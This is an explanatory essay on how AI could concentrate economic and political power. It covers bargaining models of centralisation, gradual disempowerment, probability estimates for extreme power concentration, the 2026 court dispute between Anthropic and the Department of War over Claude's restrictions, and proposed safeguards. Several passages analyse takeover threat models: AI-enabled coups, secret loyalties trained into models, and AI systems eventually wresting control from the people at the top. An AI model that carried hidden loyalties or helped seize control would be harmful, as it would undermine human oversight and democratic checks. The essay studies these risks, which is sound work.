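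The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could run two cafés. The three parties can't write a contract that covers everything, so each puts effort into the business according to what it expects to earn from later bargaining. Ownership matters because a manager who owns the café can threaten to run it alone. In the model, each party's share of the proceeds depends on how much it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the three could join.

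Let V be the value of a manager's extra effort when working with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés and coordinates them, that value rises to λV. A manager who owns a café can realise αV alone, where α is between 0 and 1. A manager joins when only headquarters is present in one-sixth of the possible orders, and joins before headquarters in half of them. The case in which all three cooperate is the same under either form of ownership, so a manager's incentive is stronger under central ownership when

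λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. If a manager could realise 20% of the value alone (α = 0.2), central ownership is certainly better once coordination makes effort at least 1.6 times as valuable, and it may be better even below that figure.

The result changes if each manager has knowledge that nobody else can use, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A café is then worth nothing to headquarters without its manager, and owning both cafés gives headquarters no advantage in bargaining with either manager. Managers do better as owners, much as Hayek argued. But if AI can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from sales records and conversations, the knowledge can move to headquarters and the original condition applies again.

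Headquarters also has to be able to process all this information. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs coordination to make effort about 12 times as valuable. That figure falls to 2.4 if AI lets the headquarters handle 50 cafés, and to 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

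Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in American shops. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and managers there came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of US retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Other research finds that companies that invest more in information technology grow larger.

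This evidence fits the model but doesn't test the part about advanced AI. The cookie software didn't acquire the knowledge a manager had gained from experience, and retail chains also grew because of cheap transport and bulk buying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also expect some decisions to stay local, such as when a drone has milliseconds to react or the law requires a human judge.

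The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the opposite could happen. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he writes that a franchise's headquarters also has hard-won knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while the manual already covers many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a café owner may no longer need the franchise. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. He also notes how quickly people have adopted generative AI, with 40% of American adults under 65 using it by late 2024.

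Both effects could occur at once. A café owner who leaves a franchise and relies on a hosted model for forecasts, orders and advertising becomes more independent of the franchise's headquarters but dependent on the model's provider. Thousands of business decisions would move from headquarters to local owners, but a single provider would still decide how the model behaves. Goldfarb's argument depends on owners being able to change provider, which requires several competing models or good open-weight ones. He also warns that making powerful AI widely available gives more people the ability to misuse it.

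Large companies can turn economic power into political power by lobbying, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI companies influence what people read when their systems search and summarise the news. In the longer term, if AI reduced the rewards of education, people might invest less in it, which could weaken democracy. Influencing a government in these ways falls well short of replacing it.

### Losing influence without a coup

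People could also lose political power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does these things more cheaply, institutions that keep relying on humans will lose out to those that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to worry about a strike or to keep its voters healthy and educated.

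The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers. This resembles the shrinking coalition in selectorate theory, except that no ruler has to plan it. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people at the top might eventually lose control to the AI systems.

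Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described a version of this in which a few humans end up in control, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In her scenario, Americans get richer and vote for the candidate who offers the most generous handouts. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Elections continue, so there would be no single day when soldiers or judges had to choose a side.

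Whether a small group would benefit depends on who owns the systems. If ownership were widespread, workers who lost their bargaining power could still live on their shares of the profits and vote as shareholders. At present, economic power is far too dispersed for Hadshar's scenario. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is about 0.06% of that income.

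### How likely is it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post for Forethought's newsletter, a writer who uses the name nonplus (2026) gives an overall estimate of about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. That figure assumes that AI far more capable than any human arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of both would put the chance that both happen and fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 14%. The estimate doesn't cover worlds in which AI stays weaker than that, or in which people lose control of it.

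More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes in which the head of a company acts without a head of government total only about 8%, mainly because the government would probably notice the company's growing power and could stop it.

These percentages are largely personal judgements. The writer combined direct guesses with a simple model, but the model's inputs were also guesses. The ranges around the results are wide, and there is no record of similar events to check them against. The writer's reasoning about who poses the greater danger is more useful than the percentages. The usual worry is about technology companies, but the writer thinks most of the danger involves a politician who already commands the police and the army.

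### States, rivals, staff and buildings

Four obstacles stand in the way of a small group that controls a leading model, and most of them are more of a problem for a company's chief executive than for a head of government:

| Obstacle | For a company's leader | For a head of government |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Police can arrest the leader, and officials can seize the company | Police and army normally follow the leader, though courts and the legislature may resist |
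| Rival developers | Competitors can sell similar AI to defenders | One government can put pressure on all the developers in its country |
| Staff | Engineers can refuse, resign or tell the authorities | Soldiers and officials can refuse |
| Data centres | Other companies own many of the chips, and the state can cut the power | Most of the equipment may be within reach of the state |

Data centres are probably the most underrated of these. The weights can be sent across a border in half an hour, but a site with a million chips cannot be moved, and it needs a power supply that someone outside can switch off. Anthropic also runs Claude on chips owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. An executive who tried to use those chips against the government would need their owners' cooperation.

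Switching off a data centre does much more harm once hospitals, banks and the police depend on the systems it runs. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) imagines a world in which every army needs AI to defend itself against other AI, and only the leading company's system is good enough. "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude," she writes. A company in that position could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

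By her account, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for two years as of June 2026. Her scenario depends on automated research turning a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in ability. If that doesn't happen, or happens slowly, a government that distrusts one company can turn to another.

Staff are still an obstacle, though AI is more likely to remove this obstacle than any other. A head of government has to deal with far more people than the head of a company does, because an army and a civil service would take much longer to automate than one company's research department.

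### The dispute over Claude in the US military

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed in public about who decides what an AI system may do. The Pentagon, known then as the Department of Defense and now as the Department of War, first used Claude for military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

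According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

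In response, the government did more than end a contract. President Trump and Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists these measures in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's record in support of them "slim".

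Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions about parallel designations:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Lin, California | Early ruling for Anthropic |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the supply-chain designation |
| 27 August | Judge Lin, California | Final ruling for Anthropic |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

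In April the appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At a later hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority eventually found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations.

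Judge Lin concluded that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. In the other court, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

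Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. By that definition, both sides had some power, but not very much. Anthropic could refuse two uses of Claude, and neither ruling required it to drop the restrictions. It could not make the department remain a customer or stop it from looking for another supplier. The government could exclude Claude from military systems, but its attempt to punish the company more broadly failed in one court. The government also did not ruin the company, which had more revenue in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. By contrast, when the Commerce Department objected to Fable 5 in June, its order cut off every user's access to the model within about a day.

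People who worry about AI-enabled coups can draw opposite lessons from the dispute. Anthropic's restrictions resemble the contract terms that Forethought recommends, and a government trying to misuse AI would want to remove such terms. But a private supplier that can decide which lawful military operations its system will support has power that no voter gave it. Thayer (2026) makes this second argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative policy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

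Neither side tested the harder cases of a supplier secretly changing a model or a president giving a clearly unlawful order. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, and the department knew what it was buying.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought wants developers to train their models to obey the law, refuse to help with coups and refuse to insert secret loyalties. But it can be unclear what is lawful just when it matters. As of late September 2026, one federal court had ruled against the government's treatment of Anthropic and another had upheld a closely related measure. A model told to follow the law could have found support for either side. Someone has to decide in advance whose interpretation the model should follow. If it follows the head of state's, the training does little to stop a head of state from using the model to seize power.

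Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. Requiring approval from several people could help, as it can with copying weights, but only if the executive can't replace those people. She would also make companies sell access to any model they use internally. That would end exclusive access, but it would also put the most dangerous abilities on the market. Anthropic could not reserve Mythos for approved organisations under such a rule unless the rule made exceptions, which the company would then have a reason to seek. Both proposals need an outside body to check that companies comply.

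A narrower version is to share powerful AI only with institutions that can check one another. Forethought recommends giving several independent parties access, and Hadshar suggests that more than one branch of government should have the best systems. A legislature with its own copy could examine a president's use of AI with equally good tools. This works only if the branches are willing to oppose each other, and they may not be if the president's party also controls the legislature.

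Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. An army could divide command of its robots among officers who answer to different institutions. But commanders want forces that act together quickly, and a rival country that accepts fewer limits may seem to gain an advantage. Pressure to relax the rule would be greatest during a war, when a president also has the best excuse to take personal command.

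Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still thinks they would help, because removing some of them would require other people's consent, and because a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never consider a coup. It also argues that even powerful people should support strong protections now, while none of them knows who would win. This argument is persuasive for a chief executive with several close rivals, but less so for one who is confident of winning.

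Slowness is another problem for any safeguard that relies on courts. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the measures it concerned, which was soon enough to protect a company that could survive the delay. But South Korea's martial law lasted six hours, and its outcome depended on whether the soldiers inside parliament would drag the lawmakers out.
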